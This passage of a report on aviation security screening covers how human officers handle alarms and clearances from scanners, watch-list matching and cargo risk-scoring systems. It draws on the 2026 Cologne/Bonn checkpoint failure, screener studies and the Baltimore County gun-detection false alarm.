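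The delay may be shorter, since officers who get four bags an hour aren't busy all the time. Two officers taking ten minutes a bag, again invented figures, would clear the pile in 100 minutes. But some bags take longer. Airport Improvement reports that before the new system, a screener took about 15 minutes to check a golf bag by hand, and Punta Gorda gets a lot of golf bags. One person would need five hours to check twenty of them.

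Meanwhile, planes are waiting. The airline Allegiant parks 12 aircraft at Punta Gorda overnight and sends them out in the morning, so a crash at that hour would hit many departures together. Somebody will point out that nearly all the bags were probably fine. Each one has about a 95% chance of passing the scanner without an alarm, but the chance that all twenty would pass is much lower:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

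So there is a 64% chance the pile contains at least one bag the scanner has flagged or would flag. The alarm would almost certainly be false, but nobody would have checked.

Scanning the bags again is much better than releasing them or searching them all. Each of the airport's three scanners can process about 700 bags an hour, so one machine could scan all twenty in under two minutes, and on average only one bag would raise an alarm. The TSA allows bags without a clearance to rejoin the line only before the point where tracking starts, so they go through the whole process again. An airport needs a conveyor back to that point or people to carry the bags, and it should decide which it will use before the computer crashes.

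### The Cologne/Bonn failure

Cabin bags need the same protection, and it apparently failed at Cologne/Bonn Airport in Germany on 13 February 2026. The airport had taken over passenger screening in early 2025, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. It was also rebuilding the Terminal 1 checkpoint and fitting every lane with CT scanners, as described in Future Travel Experience's *Cologne Bonn Airport starts security checkpoint modernisation with state-of-the-art CT technology* (2025).

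Connor (2026) writes in *Germany*, a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that the checkpoint shut at 6:37 a.m. and police cleared the secure areas of Terminals 1 and 2 as a precaution. No flights could depart for about two and a half hours.

In dpa-AFX's *Technische Störung legt Flughafen Köln/Bonn zeitweise lahm* (2026), a news agency report, the airport describes the cause only as a temporary technical malfunction at the checkpoint while it was introducing new technology. It confirmed that about 800 passengers had to leave the secure area, wait, and go through screening again with their hand luggage. Around a dozen departures were late, while arrivals landed on schedule.

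When screening resumed, the new scanners stayed off, which left about 60% of normal capacity. At that rate, a queue takes about 1.7 times as long to clear, and this one had 800 extra people. The airport handed out water and snacks, and said the queues had largely gone by evening.

The story of the bag comes from other sources, including Connor, who attributes it to the public broadcaster WDR. Staff had identified suspicious items in a carry-on bag, and the monitors clearly marked them as potentially dangerous. The bag should have gone to a separate belt for further inspection, but the conveyor carried it back to its owner, who disappeared with it into the secure area. The police began searching for the bag and its owner.

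dpa-AFX gives a similar account but marks it as hearsay. The radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) does the same, and adds that the authorities gave no exact reasons and that the role of the technology introduced the day before was still to be investigated. A bulletin from earlier in the closure, Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Sicherheitsvorfall am Flughafen Köln/Bonn keine Abflüge* (2026), has a vaguer version, also from WDR, in which items may have entered the secure area without the required check by the new scanners. That could describe the same bag, or it could mean that some items missed screening altogether.

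The version with the flagged bag is more detailed, and it is the one that lasted. By the next day, von Dewitz's *Nach eklatanter Technik-Panne* was reporting it as fact without naming a source. Up to eight lanes were open by then and waits were back to a normal 10 to 15 minutes, but three lanes with the new technology remained closed for technical checks.

On 26 February a power cut of about an hour left the airport with a single working lane. dpa-AFX's report on the power cut, *Stromausfall am Flughafen Köln/Bonn* (2026), mentions the earlier incident only as a breakdown involving new technology. In July the airport opened eleven CT lanes at a cost of about €25 million, according to dpa's *Flughafen Köln/Bonn nimmt neue CT-Scanner in Betrieb* (2026). Neither report gives a cause for the February failure, and none of this coverage makes clear whether the police found the bag.

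If WDR's account is right, the screening system raised an alarm but the tray was released anyway. The alarm may never have reached the mechanism that diverts trays, or it may have been assigned to the wrong tray. The mechanism could have jammed, or a person may have sent the tray on by mistake. Each of these causes needs a different fix, so "new technology" explains little.

A lane that released each tray only after receiving a clearance for it would have held a flagged bag even if the alarm had been lost. A jammed diverter would require another safeguard, such as a sensor and a stop beyond the diverter, as on a US hold-baggage line. Staff who see a flagged bag moving the wrong way should also be able to reach a button that stops the exit belt. It is unknown whether Cologne/Bonn had any of these safeguards.

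The one bag returned at Cologne/Bonn was so expensive because its owner was standing at the end of the belt. The passenger was unknown, according to Connor, and had already walked off among hundreds of others. A misrouted hold bag stays in the airport's hands, and its tag links it to a passenger's booking.

### Freight that is split, merged and stored

Between screening and loading, forklifts move freight, workers restack it and a truck may carry it to the airport. Photocells don't track it during these steps, so its clearance depends on the shipping documents and the people who guard it. The release rule still works if "tracked without a break" becomes "protected without a break". Freight can then be released only if it is the same freight that was cleared and nobody has had a chance to tamper with it since.

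Splitting a consignment puts the second condition at risk. Suppose a company screens 40 identical boxes, of which 25 fly tonight and 15 stay in the warehouse. Both parts can keep their clearance if the records show which boxes went where. If the warehouse then counts 16 boxes, one of them doesn't belong. Unless the labels show which one, all 16 need screening, because any of them could be the unscreened box. The extra box might also have gone out in place of one of the 25, and that flight may already have left.

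When workers merge consignments, the pallet has a clearance only if everything on it has one. Take a pallet with 12 consignments, each of which has a 0.5% chance of a missing or broken record (an invented figure, and assuming that the errors are independent). The chance of at least one problem on the pallet is:

1 − 0.995^12 ≈ 6%

That is roughly one pallet in 17. It is better to check the records before building the pallet, because afterwards one doubtful consignment holds up the other eleven. Staff then have to take the pallet apart or find a method that can screen it whole, and a dense stack of mixed goods is hard to see through.

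Goods keep their clearance in storage as long as they stay protected. They may still be cleared after a weekend in a locked, supervised warehouse, but ten minutes on an open loading dock can be enough to void the clearance. The clearance document looks the same either way, so whoever accepts the goods has to compare them with it, count the pieces and check that the seals and wrapping are intact. If something is wrong, the goods go back for screening. A supervisor who notes that a seal "probably broke in transit" and accepts the pallet is in effect clearing it again without examining it.

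Sometimes a clearance turns out to be invalid. If a company discovers on Tuesday that one of its scanners had the wrong settings on Monday, it has to find every consignment the machine cleared with those settings. If workers have since divided a consignment among several pallets, the company has to hold all of them. It can only trace these consignments if the records name the machine and the time of screening, and if someone updated them at every split and merge.

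## Overruling an alarm or a clearance

An officer can overrule a screening machine by dismissing an alarm, which releases a flagged bag, or by stopping a bag the machine has cleared. A search reveals a mistaken stop within minutes, so the passenger loses only a little time, but after a mistaken dismissal the bag leaves the checkpoint and probably nobody looks at it again.

### How sure an officer has to be

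A missed bomb is so much worse than a needless search that it can be right to search a bag that is almost certainly harmless. If missing a bomb is L times as bad as a needless search, a search is worthwhile whenever the probability of a bomb is above 1/L. If L is a million, which is an invented figure and perhaps too low, that threshold is one in a million.

In the earlier example of one bomb per million hold bags, about one alarm in 50,000 was real, which is 20 times the threshold. Suppose an officer studying the image can recognise 90% of bombs and 90% of harmless bags. The officer is nine times as likely to call a harmless bag harmless as to call a bomb harmless, so that verdict lowers the probability of a bomb to about 1 in 450,000. The officer is almost certainly right, but the bag should still be searched because the probability is above the threshold. If a second officer with the same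 ability independently agrees, the probability falls to about 1 in 4 million, and the bag can be cleared without a search.

A second officer's opinion has its full value only if that officer doesn't know the first verdict. Even then, the same misleading shape could fool both officers. A different method, such as a swab for explosive traces, is better because its mistakes have different causes. EU law requires an additional method for most explosives alarms on cabin bags.

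Stopping a cleared bag needs less justification than overruling an alarm, because the search that follows supplies the evidence. An officer who notices something odd should be able to hold the bag without asking a supervisor. The main limit is capacity, since officers who stopped every fifth bag would soon fill the search tables.

If nobody views the images of cleared bags, the reason to stop one has to come from elsewhere, such as a police tip or a baggage handler who sees a suitcase leaking. Staff then need a way to cancel that bag's clearance by its tag number before the bag reaches the aircraft.

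### Viewing every image or only the alarms

Some airports have officers look at every image, while others show them only the images that raised an alarm. To compare the two, let *a* be the probability that the machine flags a threat, *h1* the probability that an officer catches a threat after an alarm, and *h2* the probability that an officer catches one without an alarm. The share of threats caught is then:

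every image: a·h1 + (1 − a)·h2

alarms only: a·h1

With assumed values of 0.9 for *a*, 0.9 for *h1* and 0.3 for *h2*:

every image: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

alarms only: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Having people view everything catches 30 more threats in every 1,000. The gain is small because the machine misses few threats, and people miss most of those without a red frame to guide them.

If officers viewed every image, they would see 400 an hour at Punta Gorda's peak, instead of about 20. Almost all the extra images would show harmless bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become more inclined to answer "harmless".

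The comparison above ignores this by using the same *h1* for both arrangements. If officers who see only alarms use the time they save to raise their detection from 90% to just over 93%, the advantage of full viewing disappears:

0.9 × 0.933 ≈ 0.84

But *a* depends on the threat. Explosives software isn't built to find knives, so for a knife *a* is roughly zero. Officers who view every image would catch 30% of knives, while officers who view only the images that set off an explosives alarm would catch almost none. Alarm-only viewing makes sense only for threats that the software covers, which is why the EU lets cabin bags skip human viewing only where APIDS also analyses the images.

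An airport can compromise by showing officers a random sample of the cleared images. This adds little detection. With the same assumed values, reviewing a tenth of them adds:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

That is three threats per 1,000. At Punta Gorda it would add 38 images an hour to the 20 alarms, nearly tripling the number each officer views.

The better reason for random review is that it lets the airport check the software's clearances. If reviewers start finding scissors that the software used to flag, something has changed. Reviewers also stay in practice at searching images without a frame to guide them, which they'll need to do when the software is off. But they will hardly ever see a real bomb, so the airport has to mix in test images to keep them alert and measure what they miss.

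### Why screeners dismiss true alarms

The calculation above assumed that officers catch 90% of the threats the machine flags. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) found that the share can be much lower. In the study, 122 airport screeners searched simulated cabin bags for guns, knives and explosives. Software drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag needed a further search.

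Hügli gives the figures in *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening. The experiment compared three simulated detectors.

| Detector | Explosives flagged | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were true | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Less sensitive | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Typical, but switched on for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

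The screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were true. They acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. But with the typical detector, they dismissed about half the true alarms on the explosives that are hardest to recognise by eye. For those explosives, the screeners and the machine together did worse than the machine alone.

Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. If seven in ten alarms are false and the object in the image looks unremarkable, "harmless" is the best guess, and screeners keep finding that it was right. The guess goes wrong when the machine has measured something the screener can't see, which is when its help would be most useful.

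The effect was much weaker for complete bombs, whose parts trained screeners can recognise. Screeners found between 79% and 88% of them, even with the detector that flagged only 21% of explosives.

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions when fewer than half of all alarms are true. In the newsletter, the instruction is to send every flagged bag to a further search, so the person looking at the screen no longer decides whether to dismiss an alarm.

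The typical detector in the table is now dated. In 2021, CASRA already expected CT scanners to bring false-alarm rates to perhaps below 5%, going by what airports and manufacturers said, and thought this could weaken the cry-wolf effect. It probably wouldn't remove the effect, because real checkpoints have far fewer threats than the experiment did. According to CASRA, simulated explosives from projected images and covert tests appear in about 1–2% of X-ray images. Take 1.5%, and a good detector that flags 90% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags. The share of true alarms is:

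0.9 × 0.015 ÷ (0.9 × 0.015 + 0.05 × 0.985) ≈ 0.22

Only about one alarm in five would be true, and nearly all of those would be tests. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.4% for half the alarms to be true. So the advice to search every flagged bag probably still applies to most detectors, including ones much better than those Hügli and colleagues simulated.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, written for US defence and homeland security programmes, recommends arranging several threat detection systems in tiers so that together they perform better than any one alone.

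Better detectors also make it practical to search every flagged bag. CASRA considers searching 20% of bags impractical, but it cites computer simulations suggesting that 5% could be searched without extra staff. That may matter more than any improvement in screeners' trust, because at 5% an airport can stop asking screeners whether an alarm is real.

### When the frame is in the wrong place

An officer who correctly dismisses an alarm on a harmless object can still clear a bag with a weapon elsewhere in it. Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 screeners at an international airport and included 99 in the analysis. The simulated detector flagged 75% of bombs and had a false-alarm rate of 7%. For one group, every wrong alarm was on a harmless bag. For another, every wrong alarm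 was a miscue, meaning it marked a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. A third group got both kinds.

Screeners who received miscues missed knives about 8 percentage points more often. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was less clear. The researchers suggest that the frame may end the search early, with the screener correctly judging the marked object harmless and then passing the bag without looking properly at the rest.

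Huegli and colleagues describe many of their effects as small but consider 8% substantial for security. In their experiment, 24% of the images contained a target. Targets are much rarer at work, so they expect the problem to be worse there. They too recommend sending every flagged bag to a further search, while screeners keep checking the images for guns, knives and bombs.

This experiment also imitated the older kind of scanner, which takes X-ray pictures from a few fixed angles. At a checkpoint with APIDS, the software might put a frame around the knife as well. That would help with knives it recognises, but a screener with several frames to check might look even less at the unmarked parts of the bag. Neither experiment tested that combination.

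### Trusting a clearance too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In screening, it is most dangerous when an officer overlooks a visible weapon because the machine cleared the bag.

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues studied how people respond to alarms and clearances. Thirty certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in greyscale images, half of which contained a target. Half of each group had a software aid that was 75% reliable and that they could turn off at any time. Three of the 15 screeners with the aid never used it.

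The screeners who used it acted on 76% of its alarms and accepted 96% of its "no target" messages. The students' figures were 58% and 88%. Oddly, the screeners followed the aid more closely but gained nothing measurable from it, while the students did better with it. The researchers measured detection by d′, which separates skill from a general readiness to say "threat":

d′ = z(share of targets caught) − z(share of harmless bags stopped)

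Here z converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve. The screeners scored 2.29 without the aid and 2.33 with it. For someone with no bias toward stopping or clearing bags, either score means catching roughly 87% of targets and wrongly stopping 13% of harmless bags. The students improved from 1.15 to 1.49 with the aid, which on the same assumption means catching about 77% of targets instead of 72%. The researchers think the screeners used the aid to confirm what they had already decided, but didn't ask the screeners about this.

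Accepting 96% of the clearances was good judgement in this test, because the aid never missed a target. For the same reason, Chavaillaz and colleagues couldn't find out what screeners do when the software clears a bag with a gun in it.

The 2025 experiment gives some idea. Its detector missed 16 of 64 bombs, yet screeners in the three groups found between 90% and 93% of all the bombs. Even if they caught every bomb that the detector flagged, they must have found at least 60% of those it missed:

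(0.90 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = 0.60

That is twice the 30% assumed earlier for threats without an alarm. If the screeners had seen only the alarms, they could have found at most 75% of the bombs. This is good evidence for having people view every image, at least for threats they have learned to recognise.

But the detector missed one bomb in four, which gave the screeners a strong reason to keep looking. A screener whose machine has apparently missed nothing for a year has much less reason to do so. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show how far attention declines over a year.

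### Real decisions at an airport checkpoint

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used real checkpoint decisions instead of a simulator. The lead authors' institute belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security. The researchers collected 33,819 X-ray images from a hub airport, along with the decisions more than 100 inspectors had made about them. They then ran detection software on the same images, and an expert judged whether the inspectors and the software had been right.

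In this study, the inspectors and the software made their decisions separately, and the researchers combined the decisions afterwards to calculate how different arrangements would have performed.

| Arrangement | Contraband caught, as published | Bags stopped, as published | Images for inspectors to view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 90.3% | 26.6% | 33,819 |
| Software only | 96.1% | 39.2% | 0 |
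| Software's alarms stand, inspectors view the rest | 100% | 42.4% | 20,579 |
| Inspectors view only the alarms | 96.1% | 25.9% | 13,240 |

Two of these results are inflated. The 100% follows from the counting method. If the inspector and the software both cleared a bag, the researchers counted it as harmless, even if it held contraband.

The 96.1% for alarm-only viewing assumes that inspectors never dismiss a true alarm. Yet the researchers' own counts show that inspectors had cleared 840 of the 8,288 contraband items that the software flagged. With those dismissals included, alarm-only viewing catches:

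(8,288 − 840) ÷ 8,627 ≈ 86.3%

That is worse than the inspectors did on their own. The true figure might be higher, because a red frame could have drawn their attention to some of the 840 items, or lower, if inspectors became used to dismissing alarms.

The counts also show the tradeoff in letting people overrule alarms. The inspectors had correctly cleared 4,473 of the bags on which the software raised a false alarm, and wrongly cleared the 840 with contraband. That is about five needless searches avoided for each missed item. An airport might accept that ratio for power banks, which made up 82% of the contraband that inspectors had stopped, but it would be terrible for bombs.

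Huang and colleagues recommend that inspectors in civil aviation not overrule the software's alarms, even though 42% of bags would then need a search. For parcels and busy metro stations, they suggest that inspectors view only the images that trigger an alarm, but warn that this could make inspectors less vigilant and more likely to miss rare contraband. Knives, tools, alcohol and other rare items accounted for only 1.6% of what the inspectors stopped, so the study provides little evidence about the items that matter most on a plane.

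### What the officer's screen should do

An officer can't judge an alarm properly without knowing what caused it. The screen should show the marked object from every available angle, along with the type of alarm. The TSA told a committee of the US National Academies that it was particularly interested in false alarms that persist because screeners lack enough information to resolve them. If the software reacted to an object's density and the officer sees only a plain block, the officer has no evidence against the alarm and should send the bag for a search.

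The danger of miscues is a reason to have the officer make two decisions, first whether the marked object is harmless and then whether the rest of the bag is. With a single "clear" button, an officer who has judged only the marked object can release the whole bag.

The time limit has to be long enough for the hard images. In the 2025 experiment, screeners typically took a little over three seconds on an image with a bomb. The limit was 15 seconds, which many airports also use. That is ample for an obvious bomb but may be too short for a cluttered bag with something odd in one corner. With a button that sends the bag to a search, an officer who is unsure doesn't have to hold up the line.

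If the officer doesn't answer, the bag must stay held. In the 2019 experiment, no answer within 20 seconds counted as "no target", which was harmless in a laboratory. At a checkpoint, the same rule would release bags whenever officers fell behind. US hold-baggage systems instead send the bag to the inspection room if the operator doesn't answer in time.

When officers dismiss an alarm, they should record why. According to the National Academies, the TSA can count how many bags are cleared by the machine, by officers on screen, and by staff in the inspection room. These totals would reveal that an officer dismisses far more alarms than colleagues do, but not why. A short entry such as "food" or "book", saved with the image, lets a supervisor check whether the officer identified the item correctly. If a dismissal turns out to be wrong, the airport can also look for others made for the same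 reason.

A drop-down list makes it quick to record the reason for an override, but busy people tend to pick whatever is at the top. Somebody has to compare a sample of the recorded reasons with the images, or the records will soon be useless.

Finally, the decision has to reach everyone who is acting on the alarm. An officer may clear a bag on screen after a colleague has called the police.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

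On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn handcuffed and searched teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because of an alert that safety staff had cancelled 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The school system uses Omnilert software to look for guns in security camera images, and the software had flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos. Although this wasn't transport screening, the sequence of an alarm, a human override and a response is the same as at a checkpoint.

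Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a safety coordinator from the county police reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

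The principal had received the cancellation but apparently hadn't noticed it. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general wrote that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

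The students' lawsuit gives a harsher account, claiming that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, says she reopened the original alert more than ten minutes later, took a screenshot and sent it to the school's police officer, who passed it on. No court has ruled on these claims.

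On either account, the image spread further than the decision to cancel the alert. A screenshot of an alert shows the suspected gun but not the later finding that there was none. Ten people in the police department had received the alert, and one of its staff had helped cancel it, but officers still arrived expecting a weapon.

The alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to the complaint. The inspector general reported that fewer than 1% of the school system's alerts have required a call to the police, so the rating does not appear to mean a 90% chance of a gun, though it is easily read that way. A system that displays such a score should also show how often similar alarms have been true.

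Someone who sees a gun has to be able to reopen a cancelled alert, because the people who cancel alerts can be wrong. WMAR-2 News quotes Omnilert as saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which goes too far. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* notes that Omnilert's product failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Reopening an alert should be a new decision, made knowing that the alert was cancelled and why, and, if time allows, after speaking to whoever cancelled it. Baltimore County Public Schools now tells administrators to take any concerns directly to its senior safety or school officials.

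The case also limits the earlier argument that stopping someone needs little justification. That argument holds for a few minutes at a search table, but a mistaken stop by armed police can kill someone. The person who orders an armed stop therefore needs much stronger evidence or a milder way to check.

The reasons for stopping people need recording too. The inspector general found no bias in the software, but the grandfather of one of the students, who is Black, asked whether the principal would have reported white students. The finding about the software doesn't cover the principal's decision. Records of who reopened which alerts, and why, would at least let someone look for a pattern in such decisions.

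The inspector general recommended that officials review how many people receive alerts, that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of by text message, and that staff be trained twice a year. Cutting the number of recipients would leave fewer people who could act on an old alert. The app would help only if it changed the alert so that an old link immediately showed the word "cancelled" and never showed the picture without it.

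An airport needs the same arrangement for alarms that are sent beyond the officer's screen. If a supervisor has sent the police a picture of a bag, dismissing the alarm should update the picture on their screens. Police on their way to the bag may not be looking at a screen, so somebody has to radio them and get a reply.

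## Correcting watch-list matches and cargo risk scores

Front-line staff can't check a watch-list match or a cargo risk score themselves, the way an officer who doubts a scanner's alarm can look inside the suitcase. An airline agent who can't issue a boarding pass, or a warehouse worker who has to hold a pallet, sees only the result, because the evidence is in another organization's database.

False watch-list matches can also repeat, because the passenger's name and date of birth stay the same. If a passenger who shares both with a person on the list takes 40 flights a year, the software may raise an alarm on all 40. By comparison, a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag a harmless suitcase checked on those flights about twice. Even if officers correctly override the watch-list alarm every time, the passenger will still have trouble on the next trip.

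### From a booking to a boarding decision

A traveller's booking details raise an alarm when they are similar enough to a watch-list entry. A reviewer, often far from the airport, then compares other details, such as passport number or place of birth, and decides whether the traveller is the person on the list. The traveller may then board as usual, board after extra screening, or not board at all.

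The choice of details to compare matters a great deal. Suppose a million people fly in a day and one in 10,000 has the same name as somebody on the list (both figures are invented). Matching by name alone produces 100 false alarms a day. If the date of birth has to match too, and birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, the number falls to:

100 ÷ (50 × 365) ≈ 0.005 a day

That is about one false alarm every six months. The true rate would be higher, because first names go in and out of fashion and people with the same name are often of similar age. But such a strict rule would miss a listed person if someone had mistyped their date of birth. Requiring only the same year of birth allows for a wrong day or month and gives about two false alarms a day, which one reviewer could easily handle.

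The reviewer needs to see both records side by side. A reviewer who sees only "92% match" can't tell that one person was born in Lagos and the other in Leeds, and is more prone to automation bias.

### What the EU requires of reviewers

The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive requires member states to process airline booking data to look for terrorists and serious criminals. It also requires a person to review every positive match individually "by non-automated means" (European Law Blog, *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*).

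That review is fairly simple when the match is with a list of known people. But the software may also look for unknown suspects by applying "pre-determined criteria". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the European Commission describes these as search criteria, based on investigations and intelligence, that pick out passengers who fit an abstract profile.

A rule might select people who book a certain route at short notice, and someone rushing to a funeral would fit it. The reviewer would find no mistaken identity or typing error, because the software applied the rule correctly. To decide whether fitting the profile means anything in this case, the reviewer needs to know which criteria the passenger met and why investigators chose them.

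The EU Court of Justice ruled on the directive in June 2022, in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), fundamental rights limit the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary. For example, member states may not apply the system to flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

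The court also held that requiring "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. It further objected that the opacity of artificial intelligence might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match, leaving the passenger no effective way to challenge it in court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes both objections and notes that member states must lay down clear and precise rules for the individual reviews.

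The scope of this prohibition is disputed. Verfassungsblog calls the wording "rather ambiguous" and reads it as allowing machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. A model that engineers train once, officials approve, and nobody changes afterwards may escape the first objection because it doesn't modify itself. The second objection still applies, since a frozen model can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning. An agency that wants to use such a model would have to show the reviewer, and if necessary a judge, what produced each match.

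Human review doesn't remove every problem with profiles. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* points out that automated processing turns assumptions about personal characteristics and risk into code. A reviewer who shares those assumptions will tend to confirm the matches. Agencies should therefore check both the software's and the reviewers' decisions for patterns.

### Redress in the United States

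Reviewing a match can prevent one mistaken refusal, but preventing the next requires correcting the record. In the United States, a traveller can request a correction through the Department of Homeland Security Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the programme as open to people whom staff have wrongly delayed, refused boarding or selected for extra screening. They can also file a freedom-of-information request or a lawsuit.

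US persons typically don't know whether they are on the watch list, according to GAO. They can describe what happened at the airport but can't respond to evidence they haven't seen, so the official who handles the complaint has to look for errors that the traveller can't point out.

GAO describes two kinds of error, and they need different corrections. Some people aren't on the list, but the system confuses them with someone who is. The entry may be valid, so deleting it would be a mistake. The correction is to add a lasting note to the system that this traveller is a different person. Other people are on the list but should no longer be, and somebody has to remove their entries from every copy of it.

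DHS TRIP uses a redress control number to prevent repeated mistaken watch-list matches. According to American Airlines' *Travel Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP) and Canadian Travel Number*, the number lets Secure Flight, the TSA programme that checks passengers against watch lists, connect a traveller with the result of an earlier redress case. If a travel agent leaves the number out of the booking, the same mistaken match can presumably recur.

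Corrections used to take a long time. Appeals averaged about 276 days in fiscal years 2011 to 2013, as GAO reported at the time. Someone who flew twice a month would have taken about 18 flights while waiting:

276 ÷ 365 × 24 ≈ 18

In fiscal year 2014, DHS TRIP set a goal of 92 days for appeals, which would still mean six flights, and cut its target for ordinary cases from 93 days to 78. These figures are more than ten years old and may not reflect current waits. But any long wait calls for a temporary measure, such as a note informing reviewers that the identity is in dispute and listing the details that distinguish the two people.

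### Scoring cargo before it is loaded

In October 2010, terrorists sent bombs disguised as printers to the United States as air freight. The bombs travelled on several flights before intelligence agencies found them. At the time, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) might not receive the data on a shipment until the plane was in the air. CBP started the Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS) programme that December and made it compulsory in 2018. Airlines, freight forwarders and certain other companies must now file the data before anyone loads the cargo.

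CBP and TSA staff assess each shipment using CBP's targeting software and other intelligence. If they find no problem, the filer receives a message that the assessment is complete. Otherwise CBP sends one of the responses below, as listed in eCFR's *Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)*, the online text of the US regulation.

| Response | Reason | Who has to act | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
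| Referral for information | The data are too vague, inaccurate or incomplete to assess | Whoever filed the data last | Corrected or clearer data |
| Referral for screening | The risk is high enough for enhanced screening | The airline, unless another filer that the TSA recognises has done the screening | Enhanced screening by a TSA-approved method |
| Do-not-load order | The cargo may contain a bomb or something else that is an immediate, lethal threat | Whoever physically has the cargo, as law enforcement directs | Nothing the airline or filer can do |

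A simple typing error can trigger a referral for information. Correcting the record then settles the case, which isn't true of a watch-list match. If the error is in a template that the shipper uses every week, somebody has to correct the template too.

If a forwarder files the data for a shipment and the airline resends it, the airline has to answer any later request for information, even though the forwarder dealt with the shipper and knows more about the shipment. An airline that resends data should therefore keep the forwarder's contact details with the data.

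The master air waybill number links a small consignment to the larger shipment it travels in. CBP explained in 2018 that it also wanted this number because, without it, officials could know that a box was dangerous but not which flight it was due to take. Some express carriers objected that they assign the number only at the last minute, so CBP required it only in certain situations.

CBP expanded the required data after incendiary devices caused fires at several European cargo facilities in July 2024. CBP's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025) added items such as the recipient's phone number and the place where the shipper packed the goods. For many shipments, the required data also include how long the customer has had an account and how often they ship.

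Reviewers have more information to work with when they can see that a shipper who appears new has been a customer for years. But each added field can also contain mistakes. CBP has extended the phased enforcement of the new requirements until 1 May 2027, partly to give companies time to fix problems with data quality.

### Who can lift a do-not-load order

CBP issues a do-not-load order when a terrorist plot appears to be in progress. An airline can't get the order lifted by scanning the cargo and finding nothing. CBP wrote in 2018 that such an order "cannot be mitigated or resolved" because of its urgency and the gravity of the circumstances. A clear scan also proves little, because a bomb can be made to look like ordinary cargo. The 2010 bombs, for example, were disguised as printers.

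Still, an order can be wrong, for example because the shipper has the same name as a suspect. CBP would presumably withdraw it, but the ACAS regulation doesn't specify which official may do so or what evidence they need. CBP's message codes for "No Load" and "Release of No Load" don't show how a security order ends, because they concern holds for invalid cargo descriptions or invalid shipper or recipient details.

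The evidence for lifting an order should address the reason for it. If the order rests on mistaken identity, officials need proof that the shipper is not the person they suspected. If they suspect the contents, explosives specialists have to examine them. In both cases, someone then has to correct whatever in the record led to the order, or the shipper's next parcel will cause another emergency.

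The EU's equivalent, Import Control System 2 (ICS2), makes a separate decision on each house consignment, an individual shipment within a larger one. According to *ICS2 Operational guidance for air cargo general* (2024), from the European Commission's customs department, DG TAXUD, one consignment may receive a do-not-load order while the others in the same filing are cleared. If they are all on one pallet, the warehouse has to take it apart. When two companies file data on the same consignment before loading, ICS2 assesses each filing independently. If one filing results in a do-not-load order and the other in a clearance, the warehouse has to obey the order.

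For less serious referrals, the guidance advises airlines to wait until the referral is closed before loading. But it calls carrying the goods anyway "a commercial decision of the carrier", though one that breaks EU customs and aviation security law. ICS2 evidently sends a message and leaves it to the airline to hold the cargo. Emirates SkyCargo, for example, tells customers that it loads nothing until every authority concerned has completed its assessment.

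US law allows staff to load a pallet with an open referral, but the plane may not leave with it. The airline must report each flight's take-off time, so CBP can check whether every referral was resolved before departure. Each violation can cost $5,000 in damages, up to $100,000 per arriving aircraft under an international carrier's bond, and CBP may impose further penalties. CBP couldn't take such enforcement action while the programme was voluntary, and companies left some referrals unresolved at departure.

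Time pressure is greatest at the warehouse, where staff can see the plane waiting. AviationPros' *What Cargo Handlers Need to Know about ICS2* reports that Lufthansa Cargo has a central team that handles communication between its stations and customs when a referral arrives. Local staff therefore don't have to negotiate with customs themselves, and the team can notice when the same shipper or faulty description keeps causing problems.

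### When the data system is down

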